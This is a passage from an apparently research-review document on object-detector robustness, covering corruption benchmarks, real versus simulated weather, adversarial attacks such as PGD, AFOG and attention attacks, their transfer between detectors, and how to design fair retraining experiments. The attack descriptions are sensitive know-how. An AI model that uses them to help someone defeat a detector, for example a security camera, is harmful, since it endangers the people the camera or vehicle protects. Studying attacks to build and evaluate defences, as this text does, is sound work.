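There is little evidence on how mild transformations affect detectors that have not been retrained, except for brightness, which is one of the 15 corruptions. The results agree that changes in brightness do little harm. Brightness was the easiest corruption for YOLO-World. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026), a comparison of several YOLO versions, found that detectors trained on COCO coped best with changes in brightness and mild blur. The paper suggests that COCO's size and variety help, because its photographs include many kinds of lighting.

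Neither COCO-C nor the 3D corruptions in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* include a plain shift, rotation or crop. The closest is elastic transform, but it distorts the objects and leaves the boxes unmoved, so we can infer little from it about a clean shift of a few pixels. NRTK's demonstration measures only how much the detector's output changes, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues select the images on which the detector does badly, so neither shows how much an average small shift or rotation lowers mAP.

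### Simulated and real bad weather

Simulated corruptions are useful in practice only if we can learn something about real ones from them. Michaelis and colleagues tested this with one Faster R-CNN trained on clear-weather BDD100K photographs and another trained on daytime ones. They also took a detector trained on ordinary Cityscapes images and tested it on Foggy Cityscapes, which contains the same streets with simulated fog.

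| Test | Clean mAP | mAP in the altered condition | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, rain | 27.8 | 27.6 | 0.7% |
| BDD100K, snow | 27.8 | 23.6 | 15.1% |
| BDD100K, night | 30.0 | 21.5 | 28.3% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, light | 36.4 | 30.2 | 17.0% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, medium | 36.4 | 25.1 | 31.0% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, dense | 36.4 | 18.7 | 48.6% |

These drops are mostly smaller than the 67% that the same kind of detector lost on Cityscapes-C. They don't show that real weather is harmless, because the "rainy" photographs in BDD100K are often so mild that *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* removes the unclear cases by hand before using the dataset to study rain. The weather comparison also used only 725 photographs for each condition, and the validation set had just 13 foggy photographs, too few for a test.

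Night was the hardest of the real conditions, and COCO-C has no equivalent, since its brightness corruption only makes images lighter. Simulated darkness can lower detection performance much more than this lightening does, as it did in the drone tests by Vinaykumar and Kamasani.

Foggy Cityscapes is more realistic than the fog in COCO-C because it takes distance into account. If β is the density of the fog, the share of an object's light that reaches a camera at distance d is

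t = e^(−βd)

In the light fog, with β = 0.005 per metre, 78% of the light from a car 50 metres away gets through. In the dense fog, with β = 0.02, only 37% does, and only 14% from 100 metres. Distant objects therefore fade first, as they do on a real road. The detector lost another five or six points each time the fog density doubled.

COCO-C simulates fog by laying a haze over a flat picture, and YOLO-World coped well with the same corruption on PASCAL-C. Nearly every detector failed in the 3D fog in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, which also depends on distance. These fog simulations differ in strength as well as in method, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results is due to distance. But good results in one kind of simulated fog don't guarantee good results in another.

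*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tests many models on both simulated and real corruptions to see whether the simulated scores predict the real ones. The real images come from ACDC, a collection of driving photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. A model's average score over the 15 simulated corruptions correlated strongly with its score on ACDC. The correlation was also strong for simulated snow alone, but weak for fog and brightness. The paper concludes that simulated corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones.

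The test doesn't support that conclusion for object detection, because it used segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. A correlation also shows only that models that do better on one test tend to do better on the other, not that a 50% drop in simulation means a 50% drop on the road.

Another result suggests that detectors respond differently to real weather and simulated corruptions. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* adds a monitor to the detector that estimates how far an image departs from clean ones. The monitor rated images with the lightest simulated corruption as worse than clean images in 84% to 89% of cases, depending on the detector. It rated real photographs as worse than clean images in only 69% of cases for heavy snow and 77% for dense fog. The real photographs came from another dataset, which may explain part of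 the difference.

Mao, Chen and colleagues published a larger test of unfamiliar images, COCO-O, in 2023. It shows COCO's object categories in bad weather and as sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos and handmade figures. A Faster R-CNN lost 55.7% of its clean score on COCO-O. This is close to the drop on COCO-C, but the similarity is little evidence about the effect of image quality, since a sketch of a dog can be sharp and still look very different from the dogs in the training photographs.

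In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors (DETR, Faster R-CNN and three YOLO models) on clear daytime driving images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC images of fog, rain, snow and night. The largest relative drop in AP50 was 62.9%, at night. Averaged over the four conditions, DETR kept the smallest share of its clear-weather score, 69%. All five detectors used the same learning rate and number of training rounds, which may not have suited DETR.

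The clear and bad-weather photographs come from different datasets, with different streets and cameras, so some of the drop would probably remain even if both sets were taken in clear weather. Rare classes add to the uncertainty. Only 23 of the 2,796 labelled objects in the fog images are buses, but buses are one of four classes and so determine a quarter of the mAP. Mahin and colleagues also count any improvement in bad weather as a drop of zero, which can hide the effect of easier scenes.

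Computer-generated scenes avoid this problem, because the same scene can appear in any weather. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) uses such matched scenes to test detectors of drones in the sky. When a box needed an overlap of only 0.25 to count as correct, snow lowered mAP by about 8 points and fog by about 6. Rain had a moderate effect and falling leaves almost none. The share of drones that the detectors missed rose by 15.8 points in snow and 12.7 in fog, while the share of false detections hardly changed. Under COCO-style scoring, which requires closer overlap, the loss in snow grew to 12.2 points, so the remaining boxes also fitted less well.

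Such scenes are simulated, and labeled real photographs remain scarce. Foggy Driving, one of the real test sets that *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists, has 101 images.

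## How far detectors fall under adversarial examples

*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested DINO, a transformer detector that scores 56.8 mAP on COCO. Random noise that changed each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels lowered the score only to 56.2. A change within the same limit, but chosen to harm the detector, lowered it to 1.44. Some older attacks left the score above 50 even with twice the limit. How far a detector's score falls therefore depends at least as much on the attack as on the detector.

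### How an attack finds a harmful change

Within the pixel limit ε, the attacker tries to raise the detector's loss, which usually combines three errors: naming the wrong class, drawing a badly fitting box, and misjudging whether a box contains an object. The attacker can try to raise the total loss or just one part of it.

With access to the network, the attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether a slightly brighter value would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this information once and moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

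next image = clip(current image + α × sign of the gradient)

Here α is the step size, and "clip" returns any pixel that has passed the limit to the limit. Jayasundara and colleagues use ε = 8, α = 2 and ten steps. A pixel with an original value of 120 starts at a random value within the limit, say 117. If a brighter pixel raises the loss, it moves to 119, then 121, and can continue up to its limit of 128. The other pixels move at the same time, which can reverse the best direction for this one, so the attacker recalculates the gradient after each step.

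An attacker without the correct labels can use the detector's own output on the clean image instead, as in AFOG, an attack that Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) present in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*.

Some attacks limit the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) tests such attacks against SSD, an older one-stage detector, on PASCAL VOC. For the image size used, the limit works out to a root-mean-square change of about 1.5 brightness levels, compared with about 20 for the lightest Gaussian noise in the corruption benchmarks. Each of six attacks still lowered SSD's AP50 from 78.7 to 2.6 or less.

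### The errors that attacks cause

According to *Out-of-the-box* (2025), attackers commonly want to remove detections, change labels or add false detections. Winter and colleagues also describe an attack that moves the boxes. Each aim needs a different search:

- **Vanishing:** The detector misses objects. AFOG has a version for this that searches for an image on which the output comes as close as possible to an empty list.
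- **Fabrication:** The detector reports objects that don't exist. AFOG's version takes the many low-confidence boxes that the detector would normally discard and pushes their confidence towards 1.
- **Mislabelling:** The detector finds an object but gives it the wrong class. The attacker can choose the class by raising the loss for the true label and lowering it for the chosen one.
- **Misplacement:** The box no longer fits. ShiftAttack raises the confidence of badly fitting boxes, so that non-maximum suppression keeps them and deletes the better ones.

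Many attacks have no specific aim and cause a mixture of these errors. An attack can also slow the detector down. PhantomSponges, for example, creates so many false boxes that non-maximum suppression takes longer.

These differences matter in use, because a car braking for an imaginary pedestrian is a different problem from a car failing to detect a real one, but they hardly show in mAP. SSD's mAP was 2.2 after a vanishing attack, 1.9 after a fabrication attack and 1.2 after a mislabelling attack.

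Attacks can also cause different errors than corruptions do. In one photograph from *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, zoom blur and fog made a detector miss most of the objects, while PGD made it report objects that weren't there. This is only one example, but it fits the drone tests, where snow and fog mainly increased the number of missed objects.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, or direct attack, the attacker knows the detector's design and parameters and can calculate its gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the results, so a common approach is to make adversarial images with a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that they also work on the target. Grey-box attacks fall in between. EBAD, for instance, combines several surrogates but also uses the target detector's loss to refine the image.

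Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) measure how well an attack carries over in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*:

transfer rate = mAP points lost by the target ÷ mAP points lost by the surrogate

Jayasundara and colleagues made adversarial images to attack DETR, which lowered its score from 42.1 to 0.97, a loss of 41.1 points. The same images lowered the score of a small version of DINO from 49.2 to 12.2, a loss of 37.0 points. The transfer rate, which is the second loss divided by the first, was 90%. It was 66% for images made to attack DINO and tested on DETR.

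These two detectors are both transformers with a ResNet-50 backbone. Adversarial images often transfer much less well between less similar designs. Nazeri and colleagues found that they transferred well between versions of DETR but poorly from DETR to Faster R-CNN. Jayasundara and colleagues suggest that transfer in the opposite direction is weak because older attacks exploit parts of convolutional detectors, such as region proposals and non-maximum suppression, that DETR-type detectors don't have.

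### Seven detectors and four attacks

Winter and colleagues ran four attacks against seven detectors trained on COCO. They tested the detectors on PASCAL VOC images and scored them by AP50. The table gives the relative drop in mAP as a percentage. An asterisk means the attack used that type of detector to generate the adversarial images.

| Detector | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD, made on YOLOv3 | OSFD, made on Faster R-CNN | OSFD, made on Mask R-CNN | PhantomSponges |
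|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 92.1* | 74.5* | 91.3* | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0* |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 95.7* | 72.5* | 90.7 | 95.7* | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| FCOS | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| DETR | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4* | 10.9 |
| YOLOX | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
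| DINO | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

CAA and EBAD both try to make detectors mislabel objects, and the table shows both at a strength of ε = 30. OSFD distorts the features that the backbone extracts, without aiming for a specific error. It transferred best between detectors, perhaps because different detectors rely on similar features. PhantomSponges, which did the least damage, adds the same pattern to every image and is designed to keep the real objects detectable.

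Faster R-CNN lost more than 90% of its score under CAA and two versions of OSFD, but only 17.2% under PhantomSponges. DINO's losses ranged from 0.7%, under a weaker version of CAA, to 40.2%, under images made on Mask R-CNN. DINO and Mask R-CNN both have a Swin transformer backbone, which may be why these images lowered DINO's score more than the others did. The paper's discussion gives 27.3% as DINO's loss under OSFD and doesn't mention the 40.2%.

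DINO looks far more robust than the other six detectors, but none of the attacks in the table used DINO, FCOS, DETR or YOLOX to make the images. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the good results of DINO and YOLOX. Much of the available attack code runs on older software that doesn't include such recent detectors.

The Mask R-CNN row shows how misleading this can be. Under CAA and EBAD, which used other detectors to make the images, Mask R-CNN lost at most 17.1% and looked about as robust as YOLOX. When OSFD used Mask R-CNN itself, the loss was 99.4%. (The paper's separate localisation and classification results for Mask R-CNN are identical to those for FCOS, apparently by mistake, so the mAP results are a safer guide for this detector.)

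### Direct attacks on transformer detectors

Two recent papers attack transformer detectors directly. Yahn and colleagues tested the AFOG attack on twelve of these detectors and cut mAP by a factor of up to 38. AFOG learns both the change to the image and a map of where changes do the most harm. These places aren't always on the objects, and in a picture of a boat they included part of the sky.

Jayasundara and colleagues attack attention, the central mechanism of a transformer. In DETR, the encoder refines the features of each part of the image by mixing in features from other parts, and attention weights determine how much each part contributes. The attack searches for pixel changes that disturb the weights at the places where the detector has found objects. One version makes all the weights equal, so every object receives the same blend of the whole image. Another reverses their order,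 so the most relevant parts contribute least. The detections collapse even though the search doesn't use the boxes or labels.

The next table shows how different kinds of image changes affected DINO with the large Swin backbone on COCO. Yahn and colleagues first reported the results for DAG, GHFD and AFOG.

| Change to the image | Pixel limit | mAP | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 56.8 | – |
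| random noise | 8 | 56.2 | 1.1% |
| DAG, made on another model | 16 | 50.7 | 10.7% |
| GHFD, made on another model | 16 | 42.3 | 25.5% |
| AFOG, direct | 8 | 7.3 | 87.1% |
| attention attack, direct | 8 | 1.44 | 97.5% |

Winter and colleagues tested the same design with other images and a more lenient score, so their 40.2% is not strictly comparable with the 97.5% here. But within this table, too, attacks made on other models did little harm, while direct attacks did a great deal. DINO's small losses in the benchmark therefore show that the available adversarial images didn't transfer to it, and are not evidence that it can resist a direct attack.

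Larger models were also vulnerable. Jayasundara and colleagues attacked eight transformer detectors, and the highest score under attack was 11.6. The model that achieved it, a version of DINO with an EVA backbone, has over a billion parameters and had scored 62.1 on clean images.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* also tested most of its detectors against direct attacks, including PGD. Those with transformer backbones did only marginally better than those with convolutional ones, although they had a clear advantage on corrupted images.

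### Results that change with the software or the image size

Even a direct attack can lose most of its effect after a small change. Winter and colleagues considered two more attacks for their benchmark but rejected both for this reason.

The first was TOG, an older set of attacks. In its most general form, it lowered the mAP of the YOLOv3 that came with its code from 78.7 to 1.9, a relative drop of 98%. On the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a widely used software library, mAP fell only from 75.8 to 59.5, a relative drop of 22%. The two versions share a design, but their parameters and image processing probably differ, and the attack was adapted to one of them.

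The second was AFOG, which alters the resized copy of an image that detectors usually make before processing it. DETR scored 80.3 on clean images and 13.2 on the altered copies. When Winter and colleagues returned the altered copies to their original size, the score rose to 66.6. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which probably destroys much of the fine pattern the attack depends on.

The relevant result depends on where the attacker can intervene. An attacker who has broken into the system and can change the image just before it reaches the network could lower the score to 13.2, while the result for someone who can only upload a photograph is closer to 66.6. The higher score doesn't guarantee safety, though, because an attacker who knows about the resizing could include it in the search.

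The stated limits are not always comparable either. In EBAD, ε is the largest change to any pixel in the finished image. In CAA, ε limits only the change in each step, so the total change can be larger. OSFD with ε = 5 changed some pixels by 7.

The largest change to a pixel is also a poor measure of how visible an attack is to people. OSFD had the smallest maximum change in the benchmark, but its images had an LPIPS of 0.19, compared with 0.11 for EBAD at ε = 10. Winter and colleagues noticed visible flaws in images with an LPIPS above 0.3. CAA at ε = 30, which caused one of the largest drops in their table, exceeded that value, so a person could often notice its changes.

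### Why attacks and corruptions need separate scales

These drops are not directly comparable with those in the previous section because the percentages measure different things. YOLOv8s lost 45% of its score on COCO-C and DINO lost 97.5% under the attention attack, but this does not show that attacks are about twice as harmful as corruptions.

The corruption score is an average over a fixed set of conditions, so two laboratories that test the same detector on COCO-C should get nearly the same result, and more computing time won't change it. An adversarial score estimates the worst case within a limit on how much the image may be changed. Nobody knows the true worst case for these detectors, and an attack shows only that the score can fall at least as far as it did under that attack.

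How far a detector's score falls depends on the attack's budget and method. On KITTI, a set of driving images, Lébé and colleagues lowered SSD's score from 79.8 to 27.5, and to 7.0 when they tripled the budget. Method can matter even more than budget. EBAD lowered DETR's score from 42.1 to 34.9 with a pixel limit of 10, while the attention attack lowered it to 0.97 with a limit of 8. A paper that used only EBAD would report a drop of 17% instead of 98%.

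Small changes within one attack also affect the result, with DINO scoring from 1.4 to 9.2 depending on how the attention attack disturbed the weights. GARSDC, which needs more than 3,000 steps, lowered DETR's score to 6.0, while AFOG lowered it to 4.1 in ten steps. The number of steps alone is therefore not a good measure of an attack's strength.

A low score under attack proves that a detector is vulnerable, but a high score may only mean that the attack was weak. In *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, the image segmentation model Mask2Former seemed slightly more robust than the others after 20 steps of PGD. With 40 steps and a quarter of the earlier limit on pixel changes, it scored 0.35%, while SegFormer scored 3.8%. The paper concludes that Mask2Former was "merely harder to attack".

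Fog and blur are also likely to occur more often than adversarial changes. The random noise at the start of this section was harmless, which suggests that a change as damaging as an attack will almost never arise by chance. The score under blur may therefore be more useful for a robot in a locked warehouse, but the worst case matters more for a security camera that an intruder wants to evade.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found no correlation between how well its detectors did under attack and how well they did under corruptions. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the detectors' worst scores under corruption were nearly all very low, which made any correlation hard to detect. The attacks were also general-purpose ones that may miss weaknesses specific to detectors.

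*Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) notes that the changes inside an adversarial patch are unrestricted. Patches would therefore need a third scale, based on their area and how conspicuous they are, so Winter and colleagues leave them out of their benchmark. Patches can be just as damaging, however. *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (Alam, 2025) reports an attack on a transformer detector in which one patch directs attention to a second patch containing the harmful pattern. The attack altered less than 1% of the input area but reduced the detector's average precision on COCO to zero.

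## Setting up a retraining test that isolates the effect of the altered images

Retraining a detector on altered images also means training it for longer, usually on more photographs, and often on photographs from the same dataset as the test images. Any of these changes could raise its score on altered images. To isolate the effect of the alterations, researchers need comparison models that match the retrained detector in everything else, and a test that doesn't favour the new model over the old one.

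### Five models to compare

Suppose a team has collected new street scenes, mutated them at random and kept the mutated images on which its detector fails. A full comparison then needs five models.

| Model | Training images | What a gain over the row above points to |
|---|---|---|
| Original | original training set | – |
| Longer training | original set, with extra training | longer training |
| Unaltered scenes | original set plus the new scenes as photographed | more data, or a closer fit to the test set |
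| Random mutations | original set plus randomly mutated copies of the new scenes | ordinary data augmentation |
| Failing images | original set plus mutated copies on which the original model fails | the choice of failing images |

The four retrained models should start from the same parameters and train for the same number of steps. The team would also need new scenes from a different source than the test images, such as another city, to tell whether an improvement comes from more data or from training images that more closely resemble the test images.

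Images that make the detector fail tend to come from difficult scenes and strong mutations. The randomly mutated images should therefore come from the same scenes and use mutations of similar kinds and strengths. Otherwise, the failing images may seem better for retraining only because they are darker or more crowded. If the altered images are copies of the original training images, they add no new scenes, so the model trained for longer on the original images also serves as the model retrained on unaltered scenes. In a test of adversarial training, random noise within the same pixel limit can replace the random mutations.

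It is easy to give two detectors unequal amounts of training, which obscures the effect of the altered images. In *Train, Test, Re-evaluate*, Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan (2026) trained a baseline hand detector on 6,507 real photographs for up to 75 epochs (passes through the training set). They trained a second detector on the same photographs plus an equal number of edited copies, in which an image generator had added gloves, jewellery or tattoos. This detector had up to 225 epochs on the combined set and then up to 20 more on the real photographs alone, so it could process about six times as many images in training as the baseline. The real difference may be smaller, because the epoch counts are upper limits and the researchers kept the parameters that did best on validation images. Measuring how much the editing helped would still require a detector trained on the same long schedule with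 unedited photographs.

The retraining sets being compared should also contain the same number of added images. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (2021) compares tools that find failing images for classifiers. One tool found far more failing images than DeepHunter, so the researchers retrained on a random sample of them about the same size as DeepHunter's set. *FuzzInsight* (2026), another classifier study, tried several criteria for guiding the search for failing images. Retraining made the classifiers much more robust under every criterion, with only modest differences between criteria. If the study had compared just one criterion with the original classifier, readers could have credited that criterion with a gain that the others also produced.

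However, adding more images doesn't always help. In *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*, Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) had 86 real training photographs and a pool of 695 synthetic and altered images made from about 100 objects. Their detector's average AP50 was 69.1 with the real photographs alone and 48.7 with the full pool added. The pool had about seven images per object, which add less variety than images of seven different objects would. Every object in the real photographs was in a person's hand, but none of the added objects in the pool's background-replacement images was.

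### How much unaltered photographs achieved

Winter and colleagues included such a control in their tests of adversarial training. They fine-tuned COCO-trained detectors on PASCAL VOC photographs, either with or without adversarial changes, using the same number of epochs and the same learning rate for both. The table shows AP50 on attacked test images.

| Detector and attack | Original | Fine-tuned on unaltered photographs | Fine-tuned on attacked photographs | Share of the gain reached without attacked photographs |
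|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, EBAD (limit 10) | 22.0 | 48.7 | 70.1 | 56% |
| YOLOv3, EBAD (limit 50) | 18.1 | 28.1 | 66.0 | 21% |
| YOLOv3, OSFD | 6.6 | 8.3 | 69.1 | 3% |
| Faster R-CNN, EBAD (limit 10) | 28.9 | 38.0 | 72.6 | 21% |

In the first row, retraining on attacked photographs raised the score by 48.1 points, but retraining on unaltered photographs alone raised it by 26.7, so more than half of the gain did not require adversarial images. Under OSFD, unaltered photographs accounted for only 1.7 of the 62.5 points gained. A single control is not enough to correct for all attacks, because the share of the gain due to unaltered photographs can range from most of it to almost none.

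Winter and colleagues attribute the control's gain to a closer match between the training and test images, which now both came from PASCAL VOC. They point out that the gain is mainly in naming objects. Under EBAD with a limit of 10, the share of objects that YOLOv3 found and named correctly rose from 42.1% to 60.9%, while its localisation score rose only from 64.7 to 65.6.

But a closer fit should also help on clean images, and YOLOv3's clean score stayed at 75.8. Faster R-CNN's clean score rose from 79.3 to 80.4, yet its score under EBAD improved much less than YOLOv3's. Another possible explanation is that the researchers reused adversarial images made against the original detector, which any fine-tuning could make less harmful. This would also fit the small change under OSFD, whose images transfer well between detectors and so should still work after the detector's parameters change. The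 researchers tested the retrained detectors against "the same set of attacks" as before, but the paper doesn't state whether they made the images again.

### Keeping test scenes out of training

A retraining study needs at least three separate groups of scenes: the original training set, the scenes in which the team searches for failures, and the test set. The team should divide the photographs before altering any of them. Otherwise, a darkened copy of a street photograph may end up in the training set and a blurred copy of the same photograph in the test set.

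Parts of test images can also leak into the training set. Behbahani and colleagues pasted hands onto their objects, then found that two of the cut-out hands came from test photographs. They discarded the experiment, rebuilt the images with hands from the training photographs and retrained all the models.

Because *DeepGD* (2023), a study of classifiers, took its retraining images from the test set, it also used a second, generated test set that contained none of them. But the generated images were transformed copies of pictures from the same test sets, so versions of one picture could still appear in both training and testing.

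Choosing test images because the original detector failed on them favors the retrained detector, even if retraining didn't improve it. Suppose two equally good detectors each miss 20% of the people in a set of mutated images, and half of the people that each one misses are the same. Among the people the first detector misses, the second finds half, so it looks much better than the first. Testing on all the mutated images, including those the original detector handled well, avoids this bias.

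### Keeping test corruptions out of training

Leaving the COCO-C corruptions out of training, as Michaelis and colleagues ask, may not be enough, because other changes to the training images can resemble them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found this with image classifiers in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained classifiers on images altered in various simple ways and tested them on motion blur, which was absent from training. Colour changes didn't help, but geometric changes helped a great deal. The training method overlaid several altered copies of an image, and overlaid copies that are slightly shifted look much like motion blur.

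The same researchers then measured how similar each set of training changes was to each test corruption. Errors tended to be lower when the similarity was greater, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions. A few similar images were enough, since the share of impulse noise in a mixture with motion blur could fall almost to zero before errors on impulse noise rose much. Training methods designed for robustness helped much less on new corruptions chosen to look unlike the usual ones, though some still helped.

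A detector study should report the gain for each corruption and compare how the test corruptions and the training images look, not just what they are called. If a detector trained on speckle noise improves on Gaussian noise but not on fog, it has probably learned to handle little besides noise.

### Stored and adaptive attacks

Adversarial images depend on the model they were made against as well as the scene, so keeping training and test scenes separate isn't enough. A stored attack, which reuses images made against the old model, is a useful test if an attacker has access only to that model. Otherwise the test needs an adaptive attack, which makes new images against the retrained detector.

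*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of that defence. If the developers change the defence, they need a new attack to test it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility", because researchers have tuned existing attacks only against existing defences.

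In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) gave the attacker the retrained detector's parameters and calculated the gradient from the final loss back through the whole network to the pixels. They also tried four step sizes and kept the most harmful one. Changing only the step size lowered one defence's AP50 from the reported 41.5 to 0.7.

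*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running several attacks and counting the most harmful one for each image. In object detection, researchers must also decide how to measure harm to a single image, because mAP is calculated by ranking boxes from all the images together. They could choose the version of each image with the highest loss.

A weak attack can make a detector look more robust than it is. On *REAP* (2022), a benchmark for adversarial patches, one adversarially trained detector scored 66.0 mAP without an attack and 65.7 when every object of a class had the same patch. The detector was still fairly robust to patches made for each individual target, but its score fell to 59.3.

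Carlini and colleagues also list warning signs of a weak attack, such as doing less harm with many steps than with one, or with a larger pixel limit than with a smaller one. Another warning sign appears in the results of Winter and colleagues, where YOLOv3 fine-tuned on EBAD images with a limit of 50 scored 68.7 on clean photographs but 70.0 on images attacked with a limit of 10. An attacker with access to this detector could have gotten the lower score by leaving the photographs unchanged.

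### Run-to-run variation and confidence intervals

Training the same detector twice gives slightly different scores, because the starting values of new layers, the order of the images and the augmentation are partly random. Researchers measure this variation by repeating training with different random seeds. On COCO it can be very small. *Order Matters* (2026) trained four detectors three times each and found standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15 points.

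Scores vary more between runs in other tests. Three runs of an aerial-image detector in *ScopeMamba-YOLO* (2026) had AP50 scores of 50.48, 50.04 and 49.80. In *Foundation Model Priors Enhance Object Focus in Feature Space* (2025), three runs scored 46.9, 46.7 and 47.4 on Foggy Cityscapes. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) ran detectors of very different sizes and designs once each, and their scores were within 1.54 points of one another. When one of them was run again, its original score proved to be the best of five and 1.08 points above the average, so chance alone could explain the differences between detectors. *Roboflow100-VL* (2025), which covers 100 datasets, found much more variation on single datasets than in averages over many.

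*Variable-Granularity Tokenization for High-Resolution Object Detection* (2026) turns this variation into a minimum difference worth reporting. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and each model has n runs, then

standard error of the difference between two averages = σ × √(2/n)

With σ = 0.0935 and three runs each, the standard error is 0.076, and the paper treats twice that, 0.15 points, as the minimum. This is slightly too low for so few runs. A t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in σ, would put the minimum at about 0.21. If σ is 0.34, as *ScopeMamba-YOLO* reports, doubling the standard error gives 0.56 points.

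Researchers can use a bootstrap to estimate how much the score depends on the particular test photographs, which repeated training doesn't show. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) describes the general method. Researchers draw as many photographs as the test set contains, allowing repeats, and calculate the score. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the scores form a 95% confidence interval. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) used at least 20,000 draws for each entry. To compare two detectors, researchers should score both on the same draws and calculate an interval for the difference. On COCO-C, they should draw each photograph together with its 75 corrupted copies, because copies of one scene are not independent.

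The interval for a difference can be wide even when the averages look clearly different. *LVIS* (2019) compared two models that scored 20.0 and 20.5, and the 95% interval for the difference, based on per-class scores, ran from 0.002 to 1.015. For the pasted hands, Behbahani and colleagues found an average gain of 3.4 points over four paired runs, with an interval from −6.3 to 19.9. That interval covers only the variation between runs, not the uncertainty from testing on just 31 photographs.

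Winter and colleagues give one score per model. The variation described here is far too small to explain a gain of 26.7 points. The 1.7 points under OSFD are less certain, because nearly all the figures for variation come from images without an attack, and scores under attack may vary more.

### Faults and their signs

| Fault | Sign in published results |
|---|---|
| Unequal training | The retrained model has more epochs, or the same number on a larger training set |
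| No control for new data | The added images come from the test dataset, and no model trains on them unaltered |
| Test scenes in training | The researchers mutated the images before dividing them, or mutated test photographs for retraining |
| Test images chosen by the old model's failures | The original scores near zero, and there are no results for the other mutated images |
| Test corruptions too similar to training | Gains are large for similar-looking corruptions and small for the rest |
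| Stored attack | The paper doesn't mention making new adversarial images, or the score under attack is higher than the clean score |
| Weak attack | One step does more harm than many, or a larger pixel limit does less harm |
| Chance | Each model has one run, and the gain is around a point or less |

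## Finding mutated images that a detector fails on and retraining on them

Software testers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means changing a program's inputs at random and recording which changes make it fail. To apply this to an object detector, a team mutates labelled photographs, picks out those on which the detector does much worse than on the originals, and adds them to the training set. Pavlitskaya and colleagues did this with a detector of people in crowds and report large improvements on clean, corrupted and adversarial images. But the detector's mAP rose by more points on clean images than on corrupted ones, so much of the gain on corrupted images may come from the detector becoming more accurate overall.

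### How the person-detection study finds failing images

Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on 10,000 of CrowdHuman's 15,000 training images, set aside the other 5,000 for the search, and tested on the 4,370 validation images. They split the images before mutating any, which keeps the test scenes out of the training set.

To find failures under natural transformations, they take random images from the 5,000 and mutate each one in a fixed order. They first change its brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness, then apply random filters that smooth it, sharpen it or emphasise its edges, and then apply the flip and the small shift. If the image then fails the acceptance test, they start again from the original. They rescale the image, to as little as half its size, and crop it only if it passes.

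In *DeepHunter*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) designed the acceptance test for image classifiers. An image passes if the share of its pixels that changed is less than α, or if every pixel changed by less than β × 255 brightness levels. Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.4, so the brightness limit is 102 levels. Painting a twentieth of the image white passes, because only 5% of the pixels change. But a brightness setting of 0.5 halves the value of every pixel, so white pixels drop by about 127 levels, from 255 to about 128, and the image fails.

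Some mutated images can still differ greatly from the original. The search has two stages, and the test in the second stage compares the new image with the mutated image from the first, so two acceptable changes can add up. In the example, a white pixel could drop from 255 to 165 and then to 75, although a direct drop to 75 would fail the test. Rescaling comes after the test, so the test doesn't measure its effect, such as shrinking a person from 30 pixels tall to 15 when the image is halved in size.

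YOLOv3 then processes the original and the mutated image. The mutated image counts as failing if

AP on the mutated image ÷ AP on the original image ≤ 0.6

A stricter version of the search uses a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.6. If the detector's AP is 70 on the original image, the mutated image fails at 0.6 when the AP is 42 or less, and at 0.3 when it is 21 or less. Every image that fails at 0.3 also fails at 0.6, so the 0.6 search collects more images, including milder failures.

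A low ratio doesn't guarantee that an image is useful for training. The detector may have failed because the mutation made the people unrecognisable, in which case it has little to learn from the image. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) ranks images for retraining differently, after finding that the number of errors of each type did not match their effect on mAP. It weights each type by the AP that correcting all errors of that type would add, divided by the number of those errors. But the paper warns that this ranking doesn't directly measure how much a detector would gain from training on an image either.

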